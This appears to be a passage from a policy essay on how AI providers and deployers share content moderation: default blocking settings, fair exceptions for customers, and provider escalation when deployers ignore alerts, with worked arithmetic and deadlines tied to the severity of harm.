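The choice of default matters if many deployers never open the settings. If 70% don't, at most 30% will block anything when blocking is off by default, but at least 70% will when it is on. There seems to be no public figure for how many AI deployers keep the defaults. Masnick thinks that users "don't want to fiddle with tons of settings", and Hogg and colleagues think most people may never look for a middleware provider. Programmers paid to build a product may well be more attentive. A change in the default may also lose some of its effect, as in Kentucky, where judges partly returned to their old habits after the law changed the default.

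Even a very good default mainly protects against carelessness. If it led 95% of deployers to block harmful requests, determined abusers could still move to the other 5%. Defaults should therefore help more with self-harm, where few people look for a lax app, than with cyberattacks.

Exceptions are unfair when the provider gives them to its biggest customers instead of those with the best reasons, as Bell's startup suspected Microsoft of doing. The harm-reduction forum has a stronger case for looser filters than most large companies do, but it may have no account manager to ask. In a fair process, the provider would judge each request by what the product does and who uses it, answer within a fixed time, and explain refusals.

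### Provider action when the deployer doesn't respond

A third design gives the deployer the first chance to act and brings in the provider if the deployer does nothing. OpenAI's escalating checks for biology and chemistry work roughly this way. OpenAI cuts the deployer off if more risky requests follow its warning email, so replying to the email isn't enough. This is sensible because a deployer can easily acknowledge a warning without reviewing anything.

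The same design could work for moderation scores in the most serious categories, although OpenAI doesn't offer it. Suppose deployers act properly on 60% of serious alerts, and the provider steps in on the rest and handles 80% of those well. Together they handle 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80, or 92%, of the alerts properly. Some deployers might relax because they know the provider will step in, but even if their share fell to 40%, the total would be 88%, still well above the 60% that deployers would have handled alone.

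The arithmetic leaves out delay. OpenAI's usual seven-day deadline is tolerable for an organisation whose users keep probing for dangerous chemistry, but useless for a student in immediate danger. The deadline has to depend on the harm. For harm that could be irreversible within minutes, such as an agent deleting a database, it has to be close to zero, which means the provider blocks first and the deployer appeals afterwards.

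The provider's response when the deadline passes also matters, and it should depend on the harm. Suspending the user responsible makes sense for a cyberattack, but cutting anyone off would be the wrong response to self-harm. In that case, the provider could make the model give crisis information in the conversation, and penalize only deployers that repeatedly leave such alerts unanswered. It would first need a way for deployers to report what they did about each alert.
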